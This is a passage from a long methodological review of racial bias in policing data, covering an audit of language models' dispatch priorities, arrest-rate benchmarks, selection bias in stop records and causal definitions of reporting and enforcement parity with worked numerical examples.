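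The content of the call mattered more than the kind of detail. In the six pairs that described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a street fight, the models gave almost every call the same high priority, and the average shift was 0.015. In the nine pairs that were more ambiguous, the average shift was 0.207. All 34 shifts of half a level or more occurred in these ambiguous pairs. Human dispatchers also do worse when the situation is unclear. In a study of 515,155 calls that Guey and colleagues cite, dispatchers accurately classified 93 percent of in-progress calls but only 83 percent of the others.

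The effect of race had no consistent direction. Describing the man as Black raised the average priority by 0.12 in English when the caller reported a drunk, aggressive man outside a bar, but lowered it by 0.22 when the caller had just been followed home at night. It did not significantly change the priority of the call about a stolen bicycle or the two calls about violence in progress. The effect of religious appearance also varied, raising the priority of a bag abandoned in the subway and lowering that of a man loitering near a monument.

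Guey and colleagues suggest that safety training may have over-corrected the models on race, but they can't confirm this from their data. A lower priority doesn't always favour Black people, because the caller who waits longer for help may be Black. The models also differed considerably, with an average shift across all calls of 0.269 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.033 for Llama 4 Maverick.

This is a careful test of a narrow question. The evidence on race comes from five scripts, two of which describe violence so clear that race could hardly matter. The audit compares "a Black man" with no description, so it does not show how the models would treat a White suspect. The location was the same in both versions, which rules out any effect from the name of a neighbourhood. The audit covers general-purpose models, but a model trained on a department's past calls could also learn differences like those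 Pandey found in Columbus.

### What officers decide at a stop

Officers have discretion when the law permits a stop but doesn't require one. An officer sent to a call has the dispatcher's code, perhaps a description, and what they can see on arrival. A description such as "young man in a dark jacket" can fit several innocent people on the same street, and the officer chooses whom to question.

Many stops begin without a call, when an officer on patrol notices someone. The officer in effect makes both the report and the stop. Police often discover drug and weapon possession this way because there is usually no victim to report it. Where police patrol therefore largely determines which of these offences enter the record.

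Officers typically record the person they stopped, the place, the time and a reason. They don't record comparable people they looked at and let pass, which is one reason why comparisons within stops can mislead.

### Arrest, citation and force are different labels

Han and colleagues code citations, arrests and uses of force the same way in their action variable (Y). This makes sense for studying how police treat people, but less so for learning who committed an offence, because these actions are evidence of different things.

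A citation records an officer's allegation, usually of a minor offence. An officer may ticket one driver and only warn another caught at the same speed, and a file of citations includes only the first. An arrest generally requires stronger grounds and often concerns something more serious, but officers can also arrest people on old warrants unrelated to the incident. Whether officers use force depends largely on how the encounter goes. They may use it on an innocent person who pulls away but not on a burglar who cooperates.

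The files also differ in what each row represents. In the Columbus force data, a row records a use of force by one officer against one person, so an incident with three officers can produce three rows. A developer who treats rows as incidents would count that incident three times.

Evidence of racial bias varies with the label too. According to Pandey's review of economic research, studies have found bias in traffic stops, vehicle searches and speeding tickets, but results on the use of force are mixed. A model trained to predict "any police action" learns a mix of these labels, weighted toward the most common action.

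### Whether the chance of arrest varies by race

Researchers often use arrests for violent crime as a proxy for offending because officers have less discretion over them. Fogliato and colleagues tested how reliable this proxy is, using about 3.5 million violent incidents recorded by police in 16 US states from 2007 to 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White. The records also describe offenders whom police never caught, so the researchers could calculate how often a known offence led to an arrest.

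| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| All five | 56% | 42% |

For every offence, police were more likely to arrest White offenders than Black offenders, but much of the difference comes from geography. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26 percent of simple assaults, and 89 percent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, the arrest rate was 54 percent, and 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 percent of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5 percent of those by White offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide rate for Black offenders. The same effect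 occurs in the hypothetical town with northern and southern districts.

Some differences remained within individual police agencies, usually with higher arrest rates for White offenders. Fogliato and colleagues tried to explain them with a statistical model that included the victim's race, injuries, weapons, the time of day and other details. The estimated effect of the offender's race changed in size, and sometimes in direction, depending on which incidents they included. They conclude that such a model cannot reveal a causal effect of race.

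They offer two possible reasons for the lower arrest rates in places with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into solving less serious violent crimes when the victim is Black, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help identify a suspect. The database has too little information about cooperation to show which matters more.

Fogliato and colleagues describe an earlier study that compared offenders within the same incident. Across all incidents, Black offenders were less likely to be arrested. When Black and White people had offended together, however, the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. Such incidents are unusual, but comparing offenders within them holds the place, the victim and the police agency fixed. The reversal suggests that the lower overall arrest rate for Black offenders has more to do with circumstances than with lenient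 treatment.

All these rates describe offences that police already knew about, so they combine the stop and the action and leave out reporting. They also describe only people recorded as offenders. The arrest of an innocent person counts as a solved case, because the database doesn't identify wrongful arrests.

Drug arrests show the opposite pattern. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), Black people account for 29 percent of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5 percent of people who use illegal drugs. These shares imply almost three times as many arrests per Black user as per non-Black user. The article also cites a 2011 study in which minority suspects were more likely to be arrested across several data sets.

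The drug comparison assumes that the people at risk of arrest are those who use drugs. Someone who sells drugs, uses them daily or buys them on the street runs a greater risk than someone who uses them occasionally at home. *Not as Simple as It Looked* (2024) points out that measured disparities in arrests change considerably with the benchmark, which may be the general population, people who use or supply drugs, or calls from the public. A different benchmark could shrink or enlarge the threefold difference.

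The results for violence and for drugs are compatible because the offences enter the record differently. An assault arrest often depends on a victim or witness willing to help, while a possession arrest depends more on where officers patrol and whom they search. In the places Fogliato and colleagues studied, arrests understate violence by Black offenders relative to White ones, while drug arrests probably overstate drug offences by Black people. A single label that combines all arrests contains both errors, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

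### A worked example with equal offending

Suppose that 10,000 incidents involve majority people and 10,000 involve minority people, all in the same context. In each group, 2,000 incidents are offences and 8,000 are not. The public reports half of the offences in each group, but it reports 12.5 percent of the non-offences involving majority people and 37.5 percent of those involving minority people.

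Police treat the two groups alike. They stop 60 percent of reported offenders and 30 percent of reported innocent people, then act against 50 percent of the stopped offenders and 20 percent of the stopped innocent people.

| Stage | Majority: offenders | Majority: innocent | Majority: total | Minority: offenders | Minority: innocent | Minority: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
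| Reports | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Stops | 600 | 300 | 900 | 600 | 900 | 1,500 |
| Actions | 300 | 60 | 360 | 300 | 180 | 480 |

Police acted against a third more minority people than majority people, although both groups offended equally and police applied the same stop and action rates to both. All 120 extra actions were against innocent people. Callers reported 2,000 more innocent minority people than innocent majority people, and police stopped 30 percent of those extra 2,000 and acted against 20 percent of those they stopped.

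The later stages correct part of the callers' error. Innocent people make up 75 percent of minority reports, 60 percent of minority stops and 37.5 percent of minority actions. For majority people the shares are 50, 33 and 17 percent. If officers never acted against an innocent person, there would be 300 actions in each group, and the callers' bias would not affect the action totals. The bias does affect them because officers sometimes act against innocent people, even though they make this mistake at the same rate for both groups.

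The apparent direction of the disparity depends on the benchmark. Police act in 3.6 percent of all majority incidents and 4.8 percent of all minority incidents. But they act on 18 percent of majority reports and only 12 percent of minority reports, so they seem to be harder on the majority. A researcher who uses calls from the public as a neutral benchmark would conclude that police are harder on the majority, because callers' bias has inflated the number of minority reports.

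The same action totals can also arise without any over-reporting of minority people. Suppose callers report 12.5 percent of innocent people in both groups, but 70 percent of minority offences and 50 percent of majority offences. Police then receive 2,400 reports about minority people, 1,400 of them about offenders. At the same stop and action rates as before, they act against 420 minority offenders and 60 innocent minority people, for the same total of 480. The majority total is still 360. The totals in a file of actions would therefore not show whether 180 of the 480 minority people were innocent, as in the earlier case, or only 60.

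## What records of stops can show about bias

Many police departments publish records of stops that list each person's race and whether officers used force. Comparing how often officers used force on the minority and White people they stopped can be a very poor test for bias, because race may already have influenced whom they stopped. Statisticians call this problem post-treatment selection, meaning that the analysis includes only people selected by a process that the supposed cause, here race, may have affected.

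Suppose officers in one town see 1,000 White people and 1,000 minority people at similar places and times. In each group, 100 people are fighting, 300 are jaywalking and 600 are doing nothing unusual. Officers stop all the fighters and all the minority jaywalkers, but none of the White jaywalkers. After a stop, they ignore race and use force on 40 percent of the fighters and 20 percent of the jaywalkers.

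| | White people | Minority people |
|---|---|---|
| Seen by officers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stopped while fighting | 100 | 100 |
| Stopped while jaywalking | 0 | 300 |
| Uses of force on fighters | 40 | 40 |
| Uses of force on jaywalkers | 0 | 60 |
| Force per stop | 40% | 25% |
| Force per person seen | 4% | 10% |

Minority people in this town are two and a half times as likely as White people to experience force, and all 60 extra cases began with a jaywalking stop that a White person would not have faced. But a researcher who has only the stop file, with no record of what each person was doing, would find more force per stop against White people and might report a bias against them. The stopped White people look more dangerous because officers never stopped White jaywalkers, who were harmless.

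### Four groups of encounters

Knox and colleagues begin their analysis before the stop, counting an encounter whenever an officer sees a civilian, even if the officer doesn't stop them. They then sort encounters by what the officer would have done with a person of each race in the same situation.

| | Officer would stop a White person | Officer would not stop a White person |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer would stop a minority person** | Always stopped (fighting) | Stopped only if minority (jaywalking) |
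| **Officer would not stop a minority person** | Stopped only if White | Never stopped |

No one can be certain which group a particular stop belongs to, because the records don't show whether the officer would have stopped a person of another race in the same situation. Stops of minority people come from the top row of the table, and stops of White people come from the left column. Only the always-stopped group is in both, so a comparison by race compares two different mixtures of situations.

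In Knox and colleagues' causal graph, race affects the stop and the use of force, and the stop affects the use of force. An unrecorded variable, such as the officer's suspicion, also affects both the stop and the use of force, so the stop is a collider. Han and colleagues later redrew this graph with criminality as a separate variable.

"The effect of race on force" can mean several things, and Knox and colleagues complain that earlier studies rarely specified which one they were estimating. In the town, the answer is different for almost every meaning.

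| Quantity | Value in the town |
|---|---|
| Effect of race on force among everyone officers see | +6 points |
| Effect among all the people they stop | +12 points |
| Effect among the minority people they stop | +15 points |
| Effect of race on what officers do once a stop has begun | 0 |
| Raw gap in the stop file (minority rate minus White rate) | −15 points |

The first three effects include the decision to stop. If the minority jaywalkers had been White, officers would have let them pass and used no force. The fourth effect excludes that decision and depends instead on how officers would treat a White jaywalker if they had to stop one.

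### What the analysis has to assume

Knox and colleagues prove that, under four assumptions, the raw gap understates the effects of race among stopped people, except in some unlikely special cases.

They first assume that officers use force only during stops that they record. This assumption is fairly safe in New York, where officers must report every stop, although minor force can still go unrecorded.

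They also assume that the "stopped only if White" group is empty. They admit that this simplifies reality, since officers may suspect a White person in a mostly Black neighbourhood of being there to buy drugs. Their New York results were similar when they dropped all stops for suspected drug deals.

The third assumption, about severity, is that among people of the same race, encounters that would lead to a stop whatever the person's race are at least as likely, on average, to end in force as encounters that lead to a stop only if the person belongs to a minority. For example, officers are presumably at least as likely to use force against someone they see committing an assault as against a jaywalker.

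The last and most demanding assumption is that officers meet minority and White people in objectively similar circumstances, once the analyst has accounted for recorded details such as place and time. It fails if, for instance, officers carry heavier weapons on patrol in minority neighbourhoods and the analyst doesn't account for neighbourhood. Testing it requires data on people whom officers did not stop. Knox and colleagues argue that selection would distort the comparison even if this assumption were true, which they don't claim it is.

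A researcher who treats the raw gap as the effect of race has to assume even more. They must assume either that officers never discriminate in whom they stop, or that, given the recorded details, force is equally likely in encounters where the officer would stop a person of any race and in those where the officer would stop only a minority person. Knox and colleagues find both assumptions implausible. The suspicion that leads an officer to stop someone can also make the officer readier to use force, and extra control variables will not remove the problem unless they capture that suspicion.

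### Working out a bound

The size of the error depends largely on ρ, the share of minority stops that would not have happened to a White person in the same situation. In the town, ρ is 300 out of 400, or 75 percent. The analyst has to get ρ from another source, because the same stop file is compatible with any value from zero to just under 100 percent.

Suppose the analyst learns from another source that ρ is 75 percent. Of the 400 minority people whom officers stopped, 100 would have faced a stop as White people too. Officers would then have used force on them at the White rate of 40 percent, or 40 times. They would have used none on the other 300. They actually used force 100 times, so 60 of those uses happened because of race, or 15 per 100 minority stops. The general formula is

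effect among stopped minority people = raw gap + ρ × force rate among stopped White people,

which here gives −15 + 0.75 × 40 = 15 points.

The effect among all 500 stopped people is harder to find because it also depends on how often officers would have used force on the 100 stopped White people if they had been minority. The file does not show how the 100 uses of force on minority people divide between fighters and jaywalkers. Under the severity assumption, officers used force on at least 25 percent of minority fighters, the average for all minority stops. The share could be as high as 100 percent if every use of force was against a fighter. The 100 White people would therefore have experienced between 15 fewer uses of force and 60 more if they had been minority.

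Adding the 60 uses already found gives a total of 45 to 120 across 500 stops, so the effect is between 9 and 24 points. This range includes the true figure of 12, and the raw gap of −15 is far outside it. If ρ were zero, the range would shrink to the raw gap alone.

### Five million stops in New York

Knox and colleagues applied these formulas to a 2019 study by the economist Roland Fryer, which compared officers' use of force against civilians of different races. By their account, Fryer reported racial bias in non-lethal force but none in lethal encounters. They reanalysed the non-lethal part, which uses New York's records of roughly 5 million pedestrian stops from 2003 to 2013. The controls in Fryer's main model include age, gender, precinct, year, the time and place of the stop, and the civilian's behaviour.

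Knox and colleagues took ρ from two earlier studies of the same city. One of them, Gelman, Fagan and Kiss (2007), compared stops with the previous year's arrests by race, precinct and type of crime. Knox and colleagues calculate from those results that differences in arrests could not account for 32 percent of the stops of Black people and 35 percent of those of Hispanic people.

Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) measured how often stops turned up evidence of the suspected crime. The rate was 3.8 percent for White people and 2.5 percent for Black people. If stops that happened only because of race never turned up evidence, they would have to make up 34 percent of stops of Black people to lower the rate from 3.8 to 2.5 percent. If some of those stops did turn up evidence, the share would have to be larger, so 34 percent is a minimum.

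The table shows how many uses of force on Black and Hispanic people would not have happened if those people had been White. Both columns include Fryer's controls.

| | Ignoring selection | Corrected for selection |
|---|---|---|
| Handcuffing | about 10,000 | about 56,000 |
| Any force, including laying hands on someone | about 75,000 | about 307,000 |
| Pointing a weapon | about 3,400 | almost five times as many |
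| Share of all 779,894 uses of force on Black and Hispanic people | 10% | 39% |

The corrected figures depend on the accuracy of ρ. Because the formula is linear, halving ρ would cut the 39 percent to about 25 percent, which is still well above 10. Knox and colleagues call their ρ conservative because past arrests may themselves reflect discrimination against Black people. But Fogliato and colleagues found that where arrest rates for violent crime differed by race within a police agency, they were usually higher for White offenders. If that was true in New York, arrests understate Black offending and the calculated ρ is too high. The arrest comparison also used stops from 1998 and 1999, several years before the period in question.

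In their reanalysis, Knox and colleagues also found a problem in Fryer's coding. For each level of force, he had dropped every stop in which officers used only a lower level. In the analysis of batons and pepper spray, this removed 99.8 percent of all uses of force. Knox and colleagues put those stops back and counted them as not reaching the level being analyzed.

Their own article needed two corrections. It had reported that officers pushed Hispanic people against a wall because of race at least 26 times per 1,000 encounters, eleven times the unadjusted estimate of 2.4. *Erratum* (2020) corrected these figures to 22 per 1,000 and nine times. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026) then reported in *Corrigendum* that, because of a coding error, their table of effects by severity of force had used a ρ of 0.35 for Black people instead of the stated 0.32. They say the resulting changes are slight and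 affect no substantive conclusion. Since a lower ρ gives a lower minimum effect, the corrected minimums for Black people should be a little smaller.

### Asking only about the later decision

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, argue that records can answer a narrower question. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads the files of arrested people and decides whom to charge. They ask how the prosecutor's decisions would change if the same files listed a different race for the person arrested. The arrest may have been discriminatory, but it happened before the prosecutor learned the person's race, so the analysis takes it as given.

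The records can answer the question if they meet a condition that Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability. In symbols,

Y(z) ⊥ Z | X, M = 1.

Here M = 1 means that police arrested the person, Z is race as the prosecutor perceives it, X is the rest of the recorded information, and Y(z) is the charging decision the prosecutor would make if they perceived race z. The condition requires that, among arrested people with the same recorded details, those of different races would have the same chance of a charge if the prosecutor perceived them all as the same race. Each set of recorded details must also include arrested people of both races so that they can be compared.

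Gaebler and colleagues tested this with simulated arrests in which officers discriminated both in whom they arrested and in what they wrote in their reports. The simulated prosecutor relied only on race, criminal record and the officer's report. When the analyst had all three, the estimates of the prosecutor's bias were accurate no matter how biased the arrests were, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value 94 to 96 percent of the time. Without the officer's report, the estimates were too low and the intervals contained the true value at most 30 percent of the time.

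They then examined 25,918 real felony arrests in a large US county from 2013 to 2019. Prosecutors charged 51 percent of the Black people and 50 percent of the White people. After adjustment for case details, the charging rate was 0.8 percentage points lower for Black people, with a confidence interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher. If nothing important is missing from the data, prosecutors in this county treated Black and White people with similar files much alike. This result doesn't rule out police bias, because if officers write harsher reports about Black suspects, prosecutors who follow those reports faithfully will show no bias by this measure.

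The same approach gives a very limited answer in the town. If the file recorded conduct, an analyst could compare minority and White fighters and would correctly find no bias after the stop. The analyst could not compare jaywalkers by race, because officers stopped no White ones, so the estimate would leave out the 60 uses of force on minority jaywalkers.

### Whether the condition is believable

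*Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020), a response to early drafts of this argument, calls subset ignorability a "knife-edge" condition, meaning that it holds only if several unknown quantities happen to balance exactly. In an ideal experiment that randomly assigned the race of the person in each encounter, officers might stop White people only for assault but minority people for jaywalking as well. Subset ignorability would then require officers to use force equally often on jaywalkers and on people committing assault. If minority and White encounters also differed from the start in unrecorded ways, the bias from those differences would have to cancel the bias from selection exactly.

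The objection is strong when the file omits something that influenced the decision, but subset ignorability does not depend on coincidence when the file is complete. In the simulation, two people with the same criminal record and the same report are comparable for the purposes of the prosecutor's decision, however they came to be arrested. Knox and colleagues agree that the bias disappears if no hidden factor links the stop to the later decision, but they doubt that this condition ever holds for an officer on the street.

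The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the records contain. Records seem a reasonable basis for studying charging decisions, because prosecutors work largely from documents that researchers can also obtain. They seem a poor basis for studying force, because an officer deciding whether to use it responds to tone of voice, sudden movements and their own mood, and the only written account comes from that officer afterwards.

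Both sides have made concessions. According to Knox and colleagues, an early draft of the opposing paper said that the results hold whether one person or two make the decisions. The revised version describes force as a difficult case, because the same officer makes both decisions and it is hard to imagine changing the person's perceived race in between. Perceived race could sometimes change, for example if a driver's licence bears a name the officer didn't expect. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that they sometimes called their own assumptions "necessary" in ways that could mislead.

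### Effects among stopped people can point the wrong way

Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020) warn in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* that even a correct estimate of the effect among stopped people may have the opposite sign from the effect among everyone police see.

In one example, 99 percent of the people police see are White. Officers would stop 10 percent of people whatever their race, another 6 percent only if they were a minority, and 5 percent only if they were White. Officers are also slightly more likely to use force on minority people after a stop. Being a minority therefore raises a person's risk of force overall, but its average effect among stopped people is negative.

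This happens because almost everyone in the stop file is White. The file includes the White people whom officers would not have stopped if they had been minority, but it leaves out the slightly larger number whom officers would have stopped only if they had been minority. Knox and colleagues assume that the "stopped only if White" group is empty. This assumption is more important than it first appears, because it rules out the reversal in this example.

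Zhao and colleagues prefer to estimate a causal risk ratio, which is the probability of force if the person in an encounter is minority, divided by the probability if the person is White. It covers the stop and what follows, for everyone police see. They show that it equals the product of two ratios:

- the force rate in minority stops divided by the force rate in White stops;
- the odds that a stopped person is minority divided by the odds that a person police see is minority.

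In the town, the first ratio is 25 ÷ 40, or 0.625. Officers stop four minority people for every White person but see equal numbers of each, so the second ratio is 4. The product is 2.5, which matches the ratio of 10 percent to 4 percent in the table.

This method requires knowing the racial mix of the people police see, but not how many they see. It does not need the assumptions about severity and about White-only stops, but it still requires complete reporting of stops and comparable circumstances for both races.

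In New York's stop records, Black people were 1.29 times as likely as White people to experience force after a stop. Zhao and colleagues had no data on whom officers saw, so they used population surveys instead. The risk ratio rose to 13.6 with a census survey of the New York metropolitan area and to 32.3 with a national survey about contact with police. Their other estimates fell in between.

These figures are much less certain than their narrow confidence intervals suggest. The census survey counts residents and the police survey covers the whole country, so neither measures whom New York officers see. The estimates also do not adjust for location or behaviour, so they may overstate the effect of race, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

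Under the assumptions of Knox and colleagues, the second ratio equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of stops of Black people that a White person would not have faced. Their ρ of 0.32 makes the second ratio about 1.5 and the risk ratio roughly 1.9. For the risk ratio to reach 13.6, ρ would have to be about 0.9. The estimates differ mainly because Knox and colleagues' ρ comes from a comparison that takes past arrests and precinct into account, while the 13.6 comes from treating every difference between the stop file and the population as an effect of race. Neither benchmark is right, but both imply that 1.29 is too low.

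Zhao and colleagues also calculated a ratio for each precinct from its resident population. The weakness of using residents is particularly clear in the precinct that covers Central Park, which had 25 recorded residents. Most of the people police saw there must have come from elsewhere.

### Counting the people police let pass

A count of the people officers saw would remove much of the guesswork. In the town, officers stopped 40 percent of the minority people they saw and 10 percent of the White people. Multiplying each stop rate by the force rate per stop shows that officers used force on 10 percent of the minority people they saw and 4 percent of the White people, which is the 6-point effect among everyone seen. The counts also give ρ, the share of minority stops that would not have happened to White people. It is three-quarters, because the White stop rate is a quarter of the minority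 rate. These calculations still assume that officers see the two groups in similar circumstances.

Researchers once collected such counts by riding along with officers, who may behave differently with an observer in the car. Knox and colleagues propose using highway speed cameras instead. The cameras photograph all passing cars, or a random sample, whether or not police pull them over. Researchers would use the licence plates to link each photograph to the car owner's home neighbourhood and to police records of any stop, ticket, search or use of force nearby at about the same time.

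They could then compare drivers who look alike to an officer. The cameras capture most of what the officer could see before a stop, including the driver's apparent race, age and gender, the car's condition and speed, and the weather. Measured speed also gives direct evidence of an offence, which police files lack.

According to Knox and colleagues, this design would identify the effect of race among all passing drivers and among the minority drivers whom police stopped, but it would give only a range for the effect among all stopped drivers. Researchers could not identify the effect of race after the stop unless they could also measure things like the officer's mood. Shootings are too rare to study this way.

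In *Causal inference and racial bias in policing*, Huang, Beck and Antonelli (2024) study pedestrian stops, using mobile phone data to estimate who is present in each New York precinct. The data are anonymous, aggregated records of how much time residents of one precinct spend in another. Suppose a precinct's residents are 10 percent Black and account for 60 percent of the time people spend there. If visitors from a precinct that is 70 percent Black account for the rest, the population present is 34 percent Black. Huang and colleagues use estimates of this kind instead of census figures in Zhao and colleagues' risk ratio.

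With census figures, bias appeared to be much lower in precincts with more Black residents. With phone data, the risk ratio varied far less from precinct to precinct, although it was still lower where more than three-quarters of residents were Black. In most precincts, both risk ratios were well above the ratio calculated from stops alone.

Phone data show who is present in a precinct, so the method works only if officers see people roughly in proportion to the time those people spend there. The phone data come from 2019, while the stops run from 2003 to 2013, but Huang and colleagues found only small changes in commuting patterns over that period.

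Huang and colleagues also estimate that a Black person is 1.38 times as likely to experience force in a precinct where 20 percent of residents are Black as in one where 80 percent are. Among people whom officers had already stopped, however, force was less likely in precincts with a smaller share of Black residents. They conclude that the difference arises mainly from decisions about whom to stop.

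This second estimate is unaffected by unrecorded differences between Black and White people, such as how often they offend or resist officers, as long as those differences are the same across the city. But it identifies only how a Black person's risk changes from place to place, not how that risk compares with a White person's in the same precinct.

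## Racial parity defined with criminality in the graph

Police stop records include only people an officer has already singled out, and even a count of everyone officers see would not show who had committed an offence. Han and colleagues start earlier, with the incident, and compare racial groups separately among offenders and among innocent people. Three of the thirteen arrows in their graph start from race, and unequal treatment by race can enter only through those three.

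Five arrows start from context (U), meaning the place and its residents' circumstances. Context affects who is there (U → D), whether that person commits an offence (U → C), how readily neighbours call the police (U → R), how soon a patrol can arrive and stop someone (U → M), and whether local officers tend to give warnings or make arrests (U → Y).

Three arrows start from criminality. A burglar is more likely than a man locked out of his own house to set off an alarm (C → R), to run when a patrol car appears (C → M), and to have stolen goods in his bag when officers stop him (C → Y). Two more arrows link the stages, because officers make stops in response to reports (R → M) and take action only after a stop (M → Y).

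The last three arrows start from race. A caller may find a minority man at a window more alarming than a majority man (D → R). An officer may be quicker to stop him (D → M) and, after the stop, quicker to arrest him (D → Y).

### Parity in reporting and in law enforcement

Han and colleagues define parity in reporting as

P(R = 1 | do(D = majority), C = c, U = u) = P(R = 1 | do(D = minority), C = c, U = u),

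for every context u and for both values of c. In words, changing only an offender's perceived race does not change the chance that the incident reaches police, and the same is true for an innocent person.

Parity in law enforcement takes the report as given:

P(Y = 1 | do(D = majority), R = 1, C = c, U = u) = P(Y = 1 | do(D = minority), R = 1, C = c, U = u),

again for every u and both values of c. Among reported offenders in the same context, police are equally likely to act against majority and minority people, and likewise among reported innocent people.

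Han and colleagues call these definitions a counterfactual version of equalized odds, a fairness standard that requires a classifier to have the same rate of correct detections and the same rate of false alarms in each group. The standard permits a high rate of false alarms as long as the rate is the same in each group. For example, police who arrested half of all reported innocent people of each race would satisfy the second definition for innocent people.

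Under the graph's assumptions, an analyst can replace do(D = d) with the observed D = d in both formulas. Context is the only variable with an arrow into race, and both definitions hold it fixed, so no common cause confounds the comparison. The two quantities become the share of incidents that people report and the share of reported incidents that end in action, each for a given race, criminality and context.

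The second definition combines the stop and the action, so unequal treatment at one stage can offset unequal treatment at the other. Suppose officers stop 60 percent of reported minority offenders and 30 percent of reported majority offenders, then act against 25 percent of the stopped minority offenders and 50 percent of the stopped majority offenders. Police act against 15 percent of reported offenders in both groups, so parity in law enforcement holds for offenders even though officers stop minority offenders at twice the rate.

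### The whole chain

In an earlier preprint of the paper, Han and colleagues had defined parity differently. They asked whether perceived race changes the chance of action from the start of an incident to its end, and they gave one definition for offenders (C = 1) and another for innocent people (C = 0). They then split that chance into two factors. With d, c and u standing for the person's race, criminality and context,

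P(Y = 1 | do(d), c, u) = P(R = 1 | d, c, u) × P(Y = 1 | R = 1, d, c, u).

The first factor is the chance that someone reports the incident, and the second is the chance that police then stop the person and act. The product has no other factors because, in the graph, police cannot act without a report and a stop.

The formula applies to the earlier example of 10,000 incidents per group, where callers reported innocent minority people three times as often as innocent majority people and police treated the groups alike.

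| | Reported | Acted against, if reported | Acted against, whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority offenders | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Minority offenders | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Innocent majority people | 12.5% | 6% | 0.75% |
| Innocent minority people | 37.5% | 6% | 2.25% |

Racial parity holds for offenders over the whole chain but not for innocent people, because innocent minority people are three times as likely to face police action as other innocent people. According to the factors, the whole difference comes from reporting.

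The published version drops the two whole-chain definitions and the product formula. Its main definitions are now parity in reporting and parity in law enforcement, which the preprint introduced as the two parts of the chain, and both are now written with the do-notation.

The change in definitions affects which systems count as fair. Suppose police know that callers over-report innocent minority people and compensate by acting against only 2 percent of those reported, instead of 6 percent. The share of innocent minority people who are both reported and acted against falls to 2 percent of 37.5 percent, or 0.75 percent, the same as for innocent majority people. This system has racial parity under the preprint's definitions, but it violates both parity in reporting and parity in law enforcement under the published ones.

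The published definitions are better for showing which stage to reform. They also count a false report as unequal treatment even when police take no action, which seems right, since a police visit is a burden in itself. But only the product formula gives the overall risk an innocent person faces.

### Why police files cannot confirm either parity

Police files lack the information needed to check parity in either reporting or law enforcement. Checking parity in reporting would require a list of all incidents, including unreported ones, that shows which involved an offence. Checking parity in law enforcement would require knowing which reported incidents involved an offence.

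The example file contains 2,000 reports and 360 actions for majority people, and 4,000 reports and 480 actions for minority people. The table shows two ways the minority figures could have arisen. In both, the majority figures come from 10,000 incidents, as before.

| Minority people | Biased callers, even-handed police | Even-handed callers, biased police |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 10,000 | 20,000 |
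| Offenders reported | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Innocent people reported | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Actions against offenders | 300 | 400 |
| Actions against innocent people | 180 | 80 |
| **Total reports** | **4,000** | **4,000** |
| **Total actions** | **480** | **480** |

In the second history, callers report 50 percent of offences and 12.5 percent of non-offences in both groups. There are more reports about minority people only because there are more incidents involving them. Police are harder on the majority, acting against 30 percent of reported majority offenders and 6 percent of reported innocent majority people, compared with 20 and 4 percent for minority people.

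The two histories imply opposite reforms, yet they produce exactly the same file.

### The test

Han and colleagues solve this by testing both parities at once. If both hold, a particular pattern must appear in the records, and an analyst can check for it without knowing who offended.

The argument begins with the assumption that race and criminality are independent within a context, so the same share of incidents involves an offence in each group. Parity in reporting then makes the innocent share among reported people, written ξ, the same for both races. This follows from a relation between odds, which are the number of offenders per innocent person:

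odds among reported people = odds among all incidents × (reporting rate for offenders ÷ reporting rate for innocent people).

Each group in the example has 2,000 offenders and 8,000 innocent people, so the odds of being an offender are 0.25. For majority people, the reporting ratio is 50 ÷ 12.5, or 4, which raises the odds to 1 and makes ξ 50 percent. For minority people, the ratio is 50 ÷ 37.5, or 1.33, which raises the odds to only 0.33 and makes ξ 75 percent. With parity in reporting, the two ratios would be equal, and so would the two values of ξ.

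Parity in law enforcement supplies the last step. If the mix of offenders and innocent people among those reported is the same for both races, and police act against each kind of person at the same rate, the overall action rate among reported people must also be the same. Han and colleagues measure departures from this pattern by the observational racial disparity:

Δ(u) = P(Y = 1 | R = 1, majority, u) − P(Y = 1 | R = 1, minority, u).

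This leads directly to their theorem that parity in reporting and parity in law enforcement cannot both hold in any context where Δ(u) is not zero. In the example, the action rates are 18 percent for majority people and 12 percent for minority people, so Δ is +0.06 and at least one parity must fail. If callers had reported 12.5 percent of innocent minority people too, there would have been 2,000 minority reports and 360 actions, and Δ would have been zero.

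A positive Δ means that police act more often against reported majority people than against reported minority people. Knox and colleagues use the opposite sign, because they subtract the White rate from the minority rate, and they divide by stops instead of reports. In the example, police act against 40 percent of stopped majority people and 32 percent of stopped minority people, so the raw gap by their method is −8 points, while Δ is +6.

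Han and colleagues at one point describe Δ as comparing people who were "reported and stopped", but their formula also includes reported people whom police never stopped. It counts them as having faced no action, so Δ includes any racial difference in the decision to stop.

### Splitting the disparity by the innocent share

Han and colleagues also rewrite Δ in terms of the people behind it. Let inn(d) be the rate at which police act against reported innocent people of race d, and off(d) the rate for reported offenders. For a given context,

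Δ = [ξ(maj) × inn(maj) + (1 − ξ(maj)) × off(maj)] − [ξ(min) × inn(min) + (1 − ξ(min)) × off(min)].

Each bracket is an average of the two action rates, weighted by how many reported people are innocent. With the example's numbers,

Δ = (0.50 × 6% + 0.50 × 30%) − (0.75 × 6% + 0.25 × 30%) = 18% − 12% = 6 points.

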